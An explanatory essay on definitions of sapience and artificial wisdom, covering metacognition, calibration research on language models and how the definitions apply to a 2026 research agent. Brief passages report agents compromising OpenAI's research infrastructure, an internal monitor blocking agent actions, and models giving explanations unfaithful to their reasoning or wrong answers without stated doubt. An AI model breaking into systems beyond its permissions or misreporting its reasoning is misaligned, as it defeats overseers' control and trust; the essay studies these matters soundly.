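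Research since 2020 seems to have started afresh. *Beyond artificial intelligence* (Jeste, Graham and colleagues, 2020) cites none of the work on sapient agents from 2003 to 2008. Neither does the proposal *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), whose 126 references also leave out Jeste. The University of Waterloo's announcement, *How to make wise AI systems* (2026), describes the research behind that proposal as the first to suggest realistic ways to integrate wisdom into AI. Eighteen years earlier, Noriega had explained how to build a sapient system in a sandbox, though it is debatable how realistic his plan was.

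### Artificial wisdom in 2020

Jeste and colleagues define human wisdom as a complex trait with several components: control of one's emotions, pro-social behaviour such as empathy, self-reflection, giving good advice, and balancing decisiveness with acceptance of uncertainty and other points of view. They consider intelligence necessary for wisdom but not sufficient. Like Damasio, they draw their evidence from patients, in this case people with frontotemporal dementia and Phineas Gage, the railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his skull in 1848. Gage's IQ was never measured, because IQ tests did not yet exist.

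They also think that only humans can truly be wise, because wisdom requires consciousness, autonomy and will. They want machines to act on wise principles by learning from experience, treating people with compassion, and helping users manage their emotions and decide well. No artificial agent could meet a definition of sapience based on their account of wisdom.

To assess such machines, they propose a version of the Turing test. An evaluator discusses moral dilemmas by text with a person and a machine, without being told which is which, and the machine passes if the evaluator can't reliably tell them apart. This tests for resemblance to a person, who may not be wise. A machine could pass by giving the muddled answers most people give, or fail because its advice was noticeably better than the person's. The second outcome is plausible. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports two studies, with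 210 participants, in which experts compared advice from language models with the most popular advice on Reddit, and the models' advice ranked significantly higher. GPT-4o also scored better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so a model that does better on benchmarks need not give better advice.

Philosophers have usually started from a broader idea. Tsai argued in 2020 that artificial wisdom is possible in principle, and later, in *Wisdom*, described a view common among philosophers and psychologists that a person is wise if and only if she knows how to live well. It is unclear what this would mean for a machine with no life of its own, unless it means knowing how its users should live. *Artificial consciousness* discusses another approach, "artificial phronesis", named after Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. On this approach, acting wisely cannot be reduced to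 rules, because real situations are complex and often new, so an agent has to learn it by practice.

A formal definition is still possible. Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as success across many environments without giving rules for succeeding. A definition of wisdom could likewise specify what a wise agent achieves, or how its thinking is organised, and leave the rest to experience.

### Problems that calculation can't settle

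Johnson and colleagues define wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, meaning those that don't yield to analytic techniques such as optimisation. They list several reasons why a problem may be intractable (the examples here are new):

| Kind of problem | What makes it intractable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| incommensurable | the values at stake have no common scale | a better job or living near a sick father |
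| transformative | the outcome will change what you want | whether to have a child |
| radically uncertain | nobody can list the possible outcomes | what a town will need in 2100 |
| chaotic | tiny differences at the start change the result | the weather at a wedding next summer |
| nonstationary | the underlying process keeps changing | flood insurance in a warming climate |
| out of distribution | it lies far beyond past experience | the first patients with a new disease |
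| computationally explosive | the best answer would take too long to compute | following every possible chess game to its end |

The last kind differs from the others because faster computers and better algorithms make more of its problems tractable, so a decision that takes wisdom today may take only calculation in ten years. If all intractable problems were like this, "wisdom" would just be a name for intelligence that is short of computing power. But someone cannot calculate how many pounds a year a visit to her father is worth, however much computing power she has. Incommensurable and transformative problems are therefore the best reason to think that wisdom has a subject matter distinct from that of intelligence.

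### One decision on two levels

The proposal divides thinking into two levels. Object-level strategies produce possible answers to the problem itself. They include rules of thumb, stories about how a situation came about and where it is heading, and formal procedures such as risk scores. People have many such strategies, which often conflict. For example, "many hands make light work" is a reason to ask for help with dinner, while "too many cooks spoil the broth" is a reason not to.

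Metacognitive strategies manage that conflict. Johnson and colleagues concentrate on six of them, which they call perspectival because they coordinate different points of view:

- intellectual humility: being aware of what one does and doesn't know;
- scenario flexibility: considering the different ways in which events could unfold;
- context adaptability: recognising how this situation resembles or differs from others;
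- epistemic deference: being willing to rely on someone else's expertise;
- perspective seeking: looking for other points of view;
- viewpoint balancing: recognising and combining interests that differ.

These strategies help to obtain the information that an object-level strategy needs, choose between strategies that disagree, and check that the result makes sense.

One of their examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. We can add details to show both levels at work. Suppose the patient has chest pain and had a rare heart operation as a child. A risk score puts her chance of a heart attack in the next month at 2 per cent and recommends sending her home. Daphne's own rule of thumb is to admit anyone whose pain she can't explain. The score and the rule are both object-level strategies, and here they conflict.

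Daphne first notices that she doesn't understand the symptoms, and that the score comes from patients who mostly never had this operation. This is intellectual humility, and it lets her see that neither strategy is well supported. She then calls her colleague for more information. He remembers two earlier episodes of the same pain, both of which began when the patient restarted some tablets for her bones and ended when she stopped them. Before accepting this explanation, Daphne considers whether the present case is similar, and learns that the patient restarted the tablets on Monday. She now has grounds to prefer his explanation to both the score and her own rule, so she defers to him. Finally, she plans to reconsider if the pain hasn't eased a day after the last tablet, because the explanation would then probably be wrong.

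A less wise cardiologist could know as much about hearts as Daphne and read a scan as quickly, but she would respond differently when her methods gave conflicting results. Recognising the dynamics of one's own search, one of the more promising ideas of 2003, is a narrow case of the same ability.

This describes an architecture and lists capabilities, but it is not yet a formal definition. Johnson and colleagues list the best way to formalise wise reasoning among their open questions. In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, an essay on automating wisdom, Ruthenis likewise complains that the field has no robust formal or even semi-formal definition, and offers candidates. The architecture does require a model to monitor its own thinking, which a test of answers alone would miss. Developers usually train a model on its outputs, and an output can please a human judge for the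 wrong reasons. A model could learn to recommend whatever Daphne would recommend without noticing a gap in its knowledge. Johnson and colleagues therefore suggest having the model state both its metacognitive strategy and its answer, and rewarding it only when the combination is right. But a model might learn to state the right strategy without using it, and they cite evidence that models' explanations are often unfaithful to their actual reasoning.

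### Confidence that matches accuracy

One part of metacognition already has a precise mathematical treatment, namely how well an agent's confidence tracks whether it is right. An agent is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, if it is 80 per cent confident in each of fifty answers, forty of them should be correct. A common measure, the expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

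$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the number of all answers, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the accuracy and the average confidence in that group.

Good calibration can be useless, as an example from Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, illustrates:

| | Model A | Model B |
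|---|---|---|
| accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| confidence when right | 90% | 95% |
| confidence when wrong | 90% | 60% |
| calibration error, in percentage points | 0 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16 |

Metacognitive sensitivity is the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones, and it is closer than calibration to knowing one's limits. A perfectly calibrated model may have the same confidence in every answer, so its confidence can't be used to identify the wrong ones. With an overconfident model, it may still be possible to catch every mistake by distrusting the answers it gives with 60 per cent confidence.

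Sensitivity has a complication of its own, because it depends on how good the agent is at the task. Someone who guesses coin tosses can't know which guesses are right, however self-aware she is. Psychologists correct for this using signal detection theory. In a task with two possible answers, such as whether someone has deleted a "the" from a sentence, skill is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of altered sentences that the agent flags, $F$ is the share of unaltered ones that it flags by mistake, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. An agent that flags 84 per cent of the altered sentences and 16 per cent of the others has a $d'$ of about 2. Researchers then work out what $d'$ an ideal observer would need to produce the agent's confidence ratings, and call this meta-$d'$. If it is 1.5, the ratio of the two is 0.75, so the agent's confidence reflects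 only part of the information that its answers were based on. A ratio of 1 is normally the best possible. As the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) explains, a higher value means that the ratings draw on something beyond what produced the answer.

### What the experiments found

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied this method to three models from 2025: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" was missing, and rated their confidence in each judgment. Each model completed at least 10,000 trials per task. Every ratio was above 0.5 and below the optimum of 1, so each model's confidence ratings partly reflected its reliability but did not use all the available information.

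The comparisons between models are more relevant to the difference between wisdom and intelligence. GPT-5's skill at spotting the missing word was more than twice that of either of the other models, but its ratio wasn't clearly better. DeepSeek was the most skilled of the three at telling speech from writing, but GPT-5's ratio on that task was 0.21 higher. One reason for caution, which Servajean and Servajean acknowledge, is that recent research has questioned whether the ratio is entirely independent of skill.

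Open questions have no two fixed answers, so Cacioli used a different measure, the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that the model's confidence removes. Confidence here means the average probability that the model gave to the words of its answer, not a rating it stated. He tested four small open models on trivia:

| Model | Correct answers | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
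| Llama-3 base | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral | 56% | 21% |
| Llama-3 instruct | 58% | 26% |
| Gemma-2 | 63% | 15% |

Of the four models, the most accurate had the least informative confidence, and the least accurate had the most informative. Four models are far too few to show that more accurate models are generally worse at judging their own answers. Random rankings would produce a pattern at least this strong one time in six, and the pattern disappeared on a second set of questions. An earlier version of the paper had reported a perfect inverse relationship. Cacioli withdrew that claim after finding that his automatic marking had rejected many correct answers, including 53 per cent of one model's.

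A finding about single models is more persuasive. Cacioli raised the models' temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. Accuracy fell, but for three of the four models confidence stayed about as informative as before. A model's performance can therefore worsen while its self-monitoring stays nearly intact.

These tasks consist of single questions, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps before it reports back. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, examined what agents do when they meet evidence that contradicts what they believe, or two sources that contradict each other. An agent might remember a figure as 78 per cent, for instance, and then find a page that gives 71. The researchers scored three behaviours:

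- identifying the conflict while working;
- trying to solve it, for example with a new search;
- admitting to the user that the answer is uncertain, if the final answer is wrong.

They ran five combinations of model and agent software, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and OpenHands with GPT-5. Conflicting passages greatly reduced accuracy. OpenHands answered 58 per cent of the factual questions correctly when the passages agreed and 3 per cent when they didn't. The more accurate combinations were not reliably humbler, and some recognised a conflict during a run but gave a wrong final answer without mentioning any doubt. Mentions of the conflicting answers were most common in the first tenth of a run, so the agents often noticed the problem and later lost track of it.

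Instructing the agents to be humble often made them admit more uncertainty but also made them less accurate. Part of the increase in admitted uncertainty may not be a real improvement, because the third score counts only wrong answers, so an agent that ended every message with "I may be mistaken" would get full marks on it. The score for identifying conflicts penalises an agent that sees them everywhere, but human annotators agreed with one another on only 76 per cent of those judgements.

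*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared 50 people with a range of models on a game in which players chose what to sample and then drew conclusions from it. With extended reasoning, models matched or exceeded the people at drawing conclusions, but not at choosing what to sample. In the cardiologist's case, this would be like interpreting the colleague's story well but not thinking to call him.

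Models can use the vocabulary of wisdom when discussing moral questions. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared people's and models' lists of the points a good answer to a dilemma should cover. Among the points that only one side raised, practical wisdom and framing always made up a larger share for the models, while consequences, harm and benefit made up a larger share for the people. These lists can't show whether a model that recommends practical wisdom also exercises it.

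### Is metacognition just another skill?

Many psychologists would say that monitoring one's own thinking is part of being intelligent. For example, a student who notices that she has misread a question gets a better mark. If developers can also train a model to monitor its own thinking, as Johnson and colleagues hope, metacognition would seem to be another skill that a capable system learns, like arithmetic or chess.

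That developers can train it doesn't prove much, since people can also train patience, and nobody concludes that patience is a form of intelligence. The argument that metacognition improves performance is harder to answer. Imagine two programs that each check 100 prescriptions for dangerous combinations. The expert is right about 95 and acts on all of them. The novice is right about only 60, but it refers 43 cases to a pharmacist, and these include 38 of its 40 mistakes. It acts on the other 57, of which 55 are right. Score each correct action as 1, each referral as 0, and each mistake as a loss:

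| Cost of a mistake | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 − 5 = 90 | 55 − 2 = 53 |
| 20 | 95 − 100 = −5 | 55 − 40 = 15 |

The expert wins easily when the penalty for mistakes is small, but the novice does better when the penalty is large because it stops when it should. Supporters of a separate definition can point out that the less skilled program has the property and the more skilled one lacks it. Legg and Hutter could reply, as usual, that their measure already counts whatever earned the novice its higher score in the second row.

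Both are right, because self-monitoring contributes to success but is not the same as success. The experiments support this. DeepSeek was better than GPT-5 at telling speech from writing but worse at identifying when its answers were correct, and temperature lowered accuracy but had little effect on monitoring. On this evidence, metacognition is more than a higher degree of intelligence.

Confidence ratings on trivia, however, only measure how well a model checks its memory or reasoning on tasks with clear answers. Johnson and colleagues distinguish this kind of metacognition from coordinating perspectives on problems without clear answers, which they mainly identify with wisdom. Nobody has yet shown with comparable precision that a model's ability to balance viewpoints varies independently of its general ability. This would be much harder to measure, because researchers can't look up whether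 someone should have taken a job or stayed near her father the way they can look up the answer to a trivia question.

A definition based on the ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$ also needs a threshold, because the ratio is a matter of degree. The only natural lower limit is zero, where confidence carries no information about accuracy. A threshold at zero would exclude a thermostat, or a program that searches without keeping any record of how its searches go, but it would include all three language models in Servajean and Servajean's study, whose ratios were well above zero. A higher threshold would need a justification from outside the mathematics.

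### The wise burglar

A skilled burglar may have excellent metacognition, but most people would call him clever or careful, not wise. He knows which alarms he doesn't understand and asks a locksmith about them. He imagines how the street looks to a neighbour, notices when a house differs from the ones he is used to, and abandons the job when something seems off. He also settles quarrels in his gang by finding a split everyone can accept.

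Johnson and colleagues accept that wisdom involves more than metacognition, and that most psychological models of it also include concern for others and the common good. They suggest that wise metacognition and this concern may still go together. People with wise metacognition tend to be more cooperative, and looking after others may best serve a person's own interests when people deal with one another repeatedly or have reputations to protect.

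That argument depends heavily on the circumstances. Say that a dealer earns 3 from each honest sale, or 5 from cheating once, after which word gets around and he earns 1 from every later sale. If $\delta$ is the chance that there will be another sale each time, honesty pays better when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} > 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which works out as $\delta > 1/2$. A shopkeeper who expects to be on the same street for years should be honest, while a man who is leaving town tomorrow should cheat. Wise metacognition would help each of them to see which situation he was in. The correlation in people may therefore reflect the fact that nearly all of them live like the shopkeeper. An artificial agent that deals with each customer once, or under a new name each time, would have less reason to behave well unless it cared about the customers.

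Many wisdom researchers include concern for others in their definitions. *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life* describes Robert Sternberg's theory of wisdom as essentially a morally grounded ability to balance different interests. *Intelligence and Moral Development* describes practical wisdom as including noticing the ethical features of a situation and succeeding in following the morally best course. In *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, Glück and Weststrate (2022) propose more specifically that concern for others, control of one's emotions and an open, exploratory attitude affect how much a person's knowledge and metacognition contribute to wise behaviour. A burglar who has no concern for the people he robs, for example, uses his self-knowledge to become better at burglary.

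Adding good ends to the definition would make it much easier to distinguish from a definition of intelligence, because skill at burglary would not satisfy it. But people disagree about which ends are good. Johnson and colleagues hope to avoid that disagreement by giving machines the right strategies for reasoning rather than the "right" values, partly because today's values may turn out to be mistaken. However, an agent can't balance viewpoints until someone has decided whose viewpoints count. If a dam would give a city cheap power but flood a valley where 300 people farm, an agent can listen humbly to both groups and still have to decide how much weight to give the farmers, people not yet born, and possibly animals.

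## What the definitions say of a language-model agent in 2026

Most definitions of sapience are older than the systems that people now call agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in a February 2026 study of how people use these systems that "there is no agreed-upon definition of what an agent is". Wooldridge and Jennings had said the same in 1995. Whether a system is sapient depends partly on which of its parts we count, so it helps to describe one example exactly before applying any definition.

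### The research agent

The example is a coding agent of the kind that AI companies use in their own research. It has:

- a language model whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while people use it;
- tools for searching the web, editing files and running programs;
- a text file of notes, which it reads at the start of each session and can add to;
- a task from a person, which it divides into subgoals, sometimes handing these to further agents.

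Developers' own documents describe most of these features. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes the standing instructions that Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5. They include a notice about events after the model's training, and add that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". Anthropic wouldn't need the notice if the model's weights absorbed the news as people discussed it. Anthropic also instructs Claude to check for newer information when it can search. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that write code, monitor experiments and create subagents to carry out tasks that researchers give them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a file of project notes when it starts.

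Suppose a researcher types: "Our spam filter's accuracy fell from 96 to 89 per cent in September. Find out why and fix it." The agent works out all its other goals from this one. It repeats the September test and compares the data with August's. It finds that one supplier has started writing the day before the month, so the filter reads 3 September as 9 March and rejects legitimate messages for being six months old. It corrects the date conversion, repeats the test, and adds a line to its notes: "This supplier puts the day first. Check the date format before training."

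### Who chooses the work

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern". By this the company meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But people still set the research priorities, chose which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to deploy a system.

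OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output. But the amount of text is a crude measure of who makes the decisions, because "stop the image project" takes four words and continuing the project might take thousands of lines of code. People also steered the agents within tasks, intervening at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

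Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from the same month, estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the estimate uses a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. In August, 26 per cent of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1 per cent in February. None of the work reached AL5, where a system would identify a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it by itself.

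AL5 requires an agent to choose its own problems and also to solve them and deploy the solutions without asking permission. A definition of sapience should separate these two abilities. An agent with only one of them falls short of AL5, so the absence of AL5 work doesn't show how often Claude suggests a problem that a person then approves.

The companies reported all these figures about themselves. In November, METR, an independent research organisation, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after eleven weeks of work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers still remained in control and used AI largely as a research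 assistant, though METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded this in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster.

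Even if all the figures are right, they show who chooses the goals, not whether a model could choose them well if allowed to. Benchmarks rarely help answer that question. In CORE-Bench, for instance, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results, so it can get full marks without considering whether the paper was worth reproducing. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems went from succeeding about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later.

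Anthropic's hiring provides some indirect evidence about whether agents have judgement. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and implementation. This may mean that agents still lack judgement, or the company might need people with judgement simply because there is so much work to check. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

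### Where this agent ends

We could define the research agent as the model alone, the model during one session, or the model together with its notes. If we include only the parts that designers install and replace together, the notes are not part of the agent, because the developer replaces the model while the research team keeps the file. After an upgrade, the new model will read the old model's note about the supplier's dates.

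The 1998 paper "The Extended Mind", by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, gives a reason for counting the notes. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes whatever he learns in a notebook and looks up a museum's address there when he wants to visit. They argued that the notebook is part of his memory because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without checking. The research agent's notes are similar if it reads them every time and acts on them by default. The case is weaker if colleagues often rewrite the file overnight, since the agent would then treat their opinions as its own findings.

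A wider boundary might also include the programs that supervise an agent. Mint reports that, according to Anthropic, all its agents' actions on its most-used internal platform first pass through an online monitor. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Noriega counts the interface that filters behaviour as part of a sapient system, so he would assess the agents and the monitor together. That seems too generous for a definition based on metacognition, because an agent hasn't noticed its own mistake if a separate program catches it.

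### Does it learn from experience?

The boundary matters most for van Otterlo and colleagues' definition by learning. Suppose one copy of the research agent spends a week on the spam filter, another spends it on something else, and both then receive new data from the same supplier. Without notes, they start the new task as identical systems and can behave differently only by chance. With notes, the first copy checks the date format, while the second may repeat the original mistake. The first copy's note is also a general rule, since it applies to data the agent has never seen.

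The agent adapts during a session too, because a record of what it has read and tried stays in the text it processes. If its first correction fails, it can work out why and try another. But the agent loses what it learns this way when the session ends, unless it writes it down.

Whether training counts as experience is a separate question. Developers first train a model to predict text, most of which other people wrote. They then use reinforcement learning, which is much more like experience because the model tries things and changes according to the results. However, every copy of a model comes from the same training. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If they all ran on one model and its training counted as their experience, an agent that had just started would be nearly as experienced as one that had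 been working all week.

The two choices lead to four different answers:

| | Training isn't the agent's experience | Training is the agent's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Notes are outside the agent | not sapient, because it keeps nothing from one session to the next | unclear, because it has learned but has now stopped |
| Notes are part of the agent | sapient only if learning some beliefs and rules is enough | sapient, if subgoals count as learned goals |

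The condition in the last cell is substantial. The agent may learn that checking date formats is a useful subgoal and adopt it in later tasks without prompting, but the goal that all its subgoals serve still comes from each new task. In this respect, the agent is like the robot arm that learned to clear the table because doing so helped it earn its reward.

### Applying the other definitions

Luck and d'Inverno's definition of an autonomous agent is easier to satisfy than the laboratories' reports suggest. The research agent might find a customer's password in a public file and stop to warn the researcher, though nobody gave it that goal. The warning could come from a preference for preventing harm that the agent acquired in training, in which case it has generated a goal from a motivation and is autonomous. But the agent could also be only following a general instruction to be helpful, which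 would not make it autonomous.

Disobedience is not good evidence of self-set goals either, because an agent may break a rule to achieve the goal it was set. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. To find out whether such agents had a goal of their own, researchers could change the task so that breaking in no longer helped. If the agents kept breaking in, that would be much better evidence.

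Judged by Skolicki and Arciszewski's approaches, the research agent does well on breadth of knowledge, but it is harder to say whether it recognises patterns in its own search. Researchers at OpenAI intervene frequently, which may be because agents often fail to notice when they are stuck or because the researchers have changed their minds about what they want.

The agent has many of the capabilities on Noriega's list, including coordinating subagents, working around a broken tool, and validating a correction before using it. It is harder to say that the agent assumes responsibility, since the researcher will have to answer for the filter if the correction makes it worse. Perlovsky's account is much easier to satisfy, because training to predict text improves the match between a model and its data. Mobus's account would require evidence that the agent considers distant consequences and other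 people's interests without being asked.

To test the agent against Brandom's account, the researcher could tell it that the supplier changed its date format on 10 September, not on the 1st, and see whether it withdraws only its explanation for the errors from 1 to 9 September. Passing would be evidence that the agent can follow reasons, but not that it has the standing to be bound by its claims.

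The table gives this reference's own verdicts. It treats the notes as part of the agent, but doesn't treat training as the agent's experience.

| Definition | Deciding fact | Verdict | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck and d'Inverno: goals from its own motivations | a person sets the task, but training may have left standing preferences | not for its main goal, possibly for side goals | medium |
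| Skolicki and Arciszewski: broad knowledge | it can work in many fields | yes | low, because there is no threshold |
| Skolicki and Arciszewski: recognising its own search | whether it notices that it is repeating a failed approach | unclear | low |
| Van Otterlo and colleagues: learning its own beliefs, goals, plans and rules | it keeps some beliefs and rules in its notes, but gets its main goal from a person | only in part | medium |
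| Noriega: competence, social behaviour, survival and insight | other people answer for its mistakes | no, unless keeping a record counts as taking responsibility | low |
| Perlovsky: improving the match between models and signals | training does this | yes | high |
| Mobus: judgement, moral sentiment, systems and strategic perspective | whether it considers distant effects unprompted | unclear | low |
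| Brandom, as an ability | whether it withdraws whatever depended on a corrected claim | probably, in short exchanges | medium |
| Brandom, as a standing in a community | people hold the researcher or company to its claims | no | medium |
| Jeste and colleagues: human wisdom | it isn't human | no | high |
| Metacognition with a threshold just above zero | similar models' confidence partly tracks their accuracy | yes | medium, because the tests used other models |
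| Johnson and colleagues: coordinating points of view | nobody has measured this with comparable precision | unclear | low |

The two definitions that give the most certain answers about a language-model agent are also the least informative, because Perlovsky's formula would include even a machine that sorts library books by weight, while Jeste and colleagues exclude every machine. Definitions that could distinguish one agent from another mostly depend on facts that developers haven't published or that nobody knows how to measure.

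### A small agent with its own goals

We can compare the research agent with a hypothetical toy robot in a playroom, called the tinkerer. It has a camera, two wheels and a pusher, and nobody gives it tasks. It remembers outcomes it has seen, such as the ball touching the wall, and can adopt any of them as a goal. It practises whatever it is improving at fastest and drops a goal when it stops improving at it. It also keeps a readable store of beliefs, plans and rules, and adds entries to it such as "the drawer sticks, so push it twice". After a month, it gets the ball to the wall in four attempts out of ten and opens the drawer in one out of ten.

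The tinkerer is an intelligent agent in the broad sense, but it is not good at achieving its goals. If its owner offered it a reward for tidying the room, it would carry on pushing the ball. These are this reference's verdicts on the pair:

| Definition | Research agent | Tinkerer |
|---|---|---|
| goals from its own motivations | not for its main goal | yes |
| learning its own beliefs, goals, plans and rules | only in part | yes |
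| broad knowledge | yes | no |
| following reasons, as an ability | probably | no, because it never claims anything |
| some monitoring of its own performance | yes | yes, because it tracks its success rates |
| coordinating points of view | unclear | no |

The first row leaves out the objection that designers chose the tinkerer's preference for improving, because that objection would seem to rule out every artificial agent.

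An agent that declines a game, like the tinkerer, and one with a broken button may both score zero on Legg and Hutter's measure. We can tell them apart by changing something that only the agent that declines would respond to. If we take away the ball, the tinkerer will soon spend more time on the drawer, while the agent with the broken button will carry on as before.

Skolicki and Arciszewski treated sapient agents as a subclass of intelligent ones. The tinkerer, which meets van Otterlo and colleagues' definition of a sapient agent, fits that scheme as long as "intelligent agent" covers anything that acts to achieve goals. But under that broad definition, calling an agent sapient implies nothing about its ability.

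If "intelligent" instead means scoring highly on Legg and Hutter's measure, sapient agents are not a subclass of intelligent ones under the definitions that base sapience on self-set goals or on learning. The tinkerer would be sapient but not intelligent, and a highly capable agent that pursued only other people's goals, kept no notes and did no further learning would be intelligent but not sapient.

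One remedy is to require a minimum level of competence, such as achieving one's goals at least half the time. The tinkerer would currently fail this requirement with the ball. If somebody polished the floor so that the ball rolled more easily, the robot might succeed six times out of ten and count as sapient, although nothing in it had changed. Measuring competence across many playrooms would avoid this problem, but the result would be much closer to a measure of intelligence.

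Treating sapient agents as a subclass of intelligent ones makes more sense if sapience means wisdom than if it means following reasons. Jeste and colleagues reasonably make intelligence a necessary condition for wisdom, because someone who knows very little about the consequences of her decisions can't reliably judge well. Following reasons also takes a good deal of intelligence, at least about language, but it doesn't require skill at anything else. A person can explain her plan for a bridge and answer every objection to it without being able to build one.
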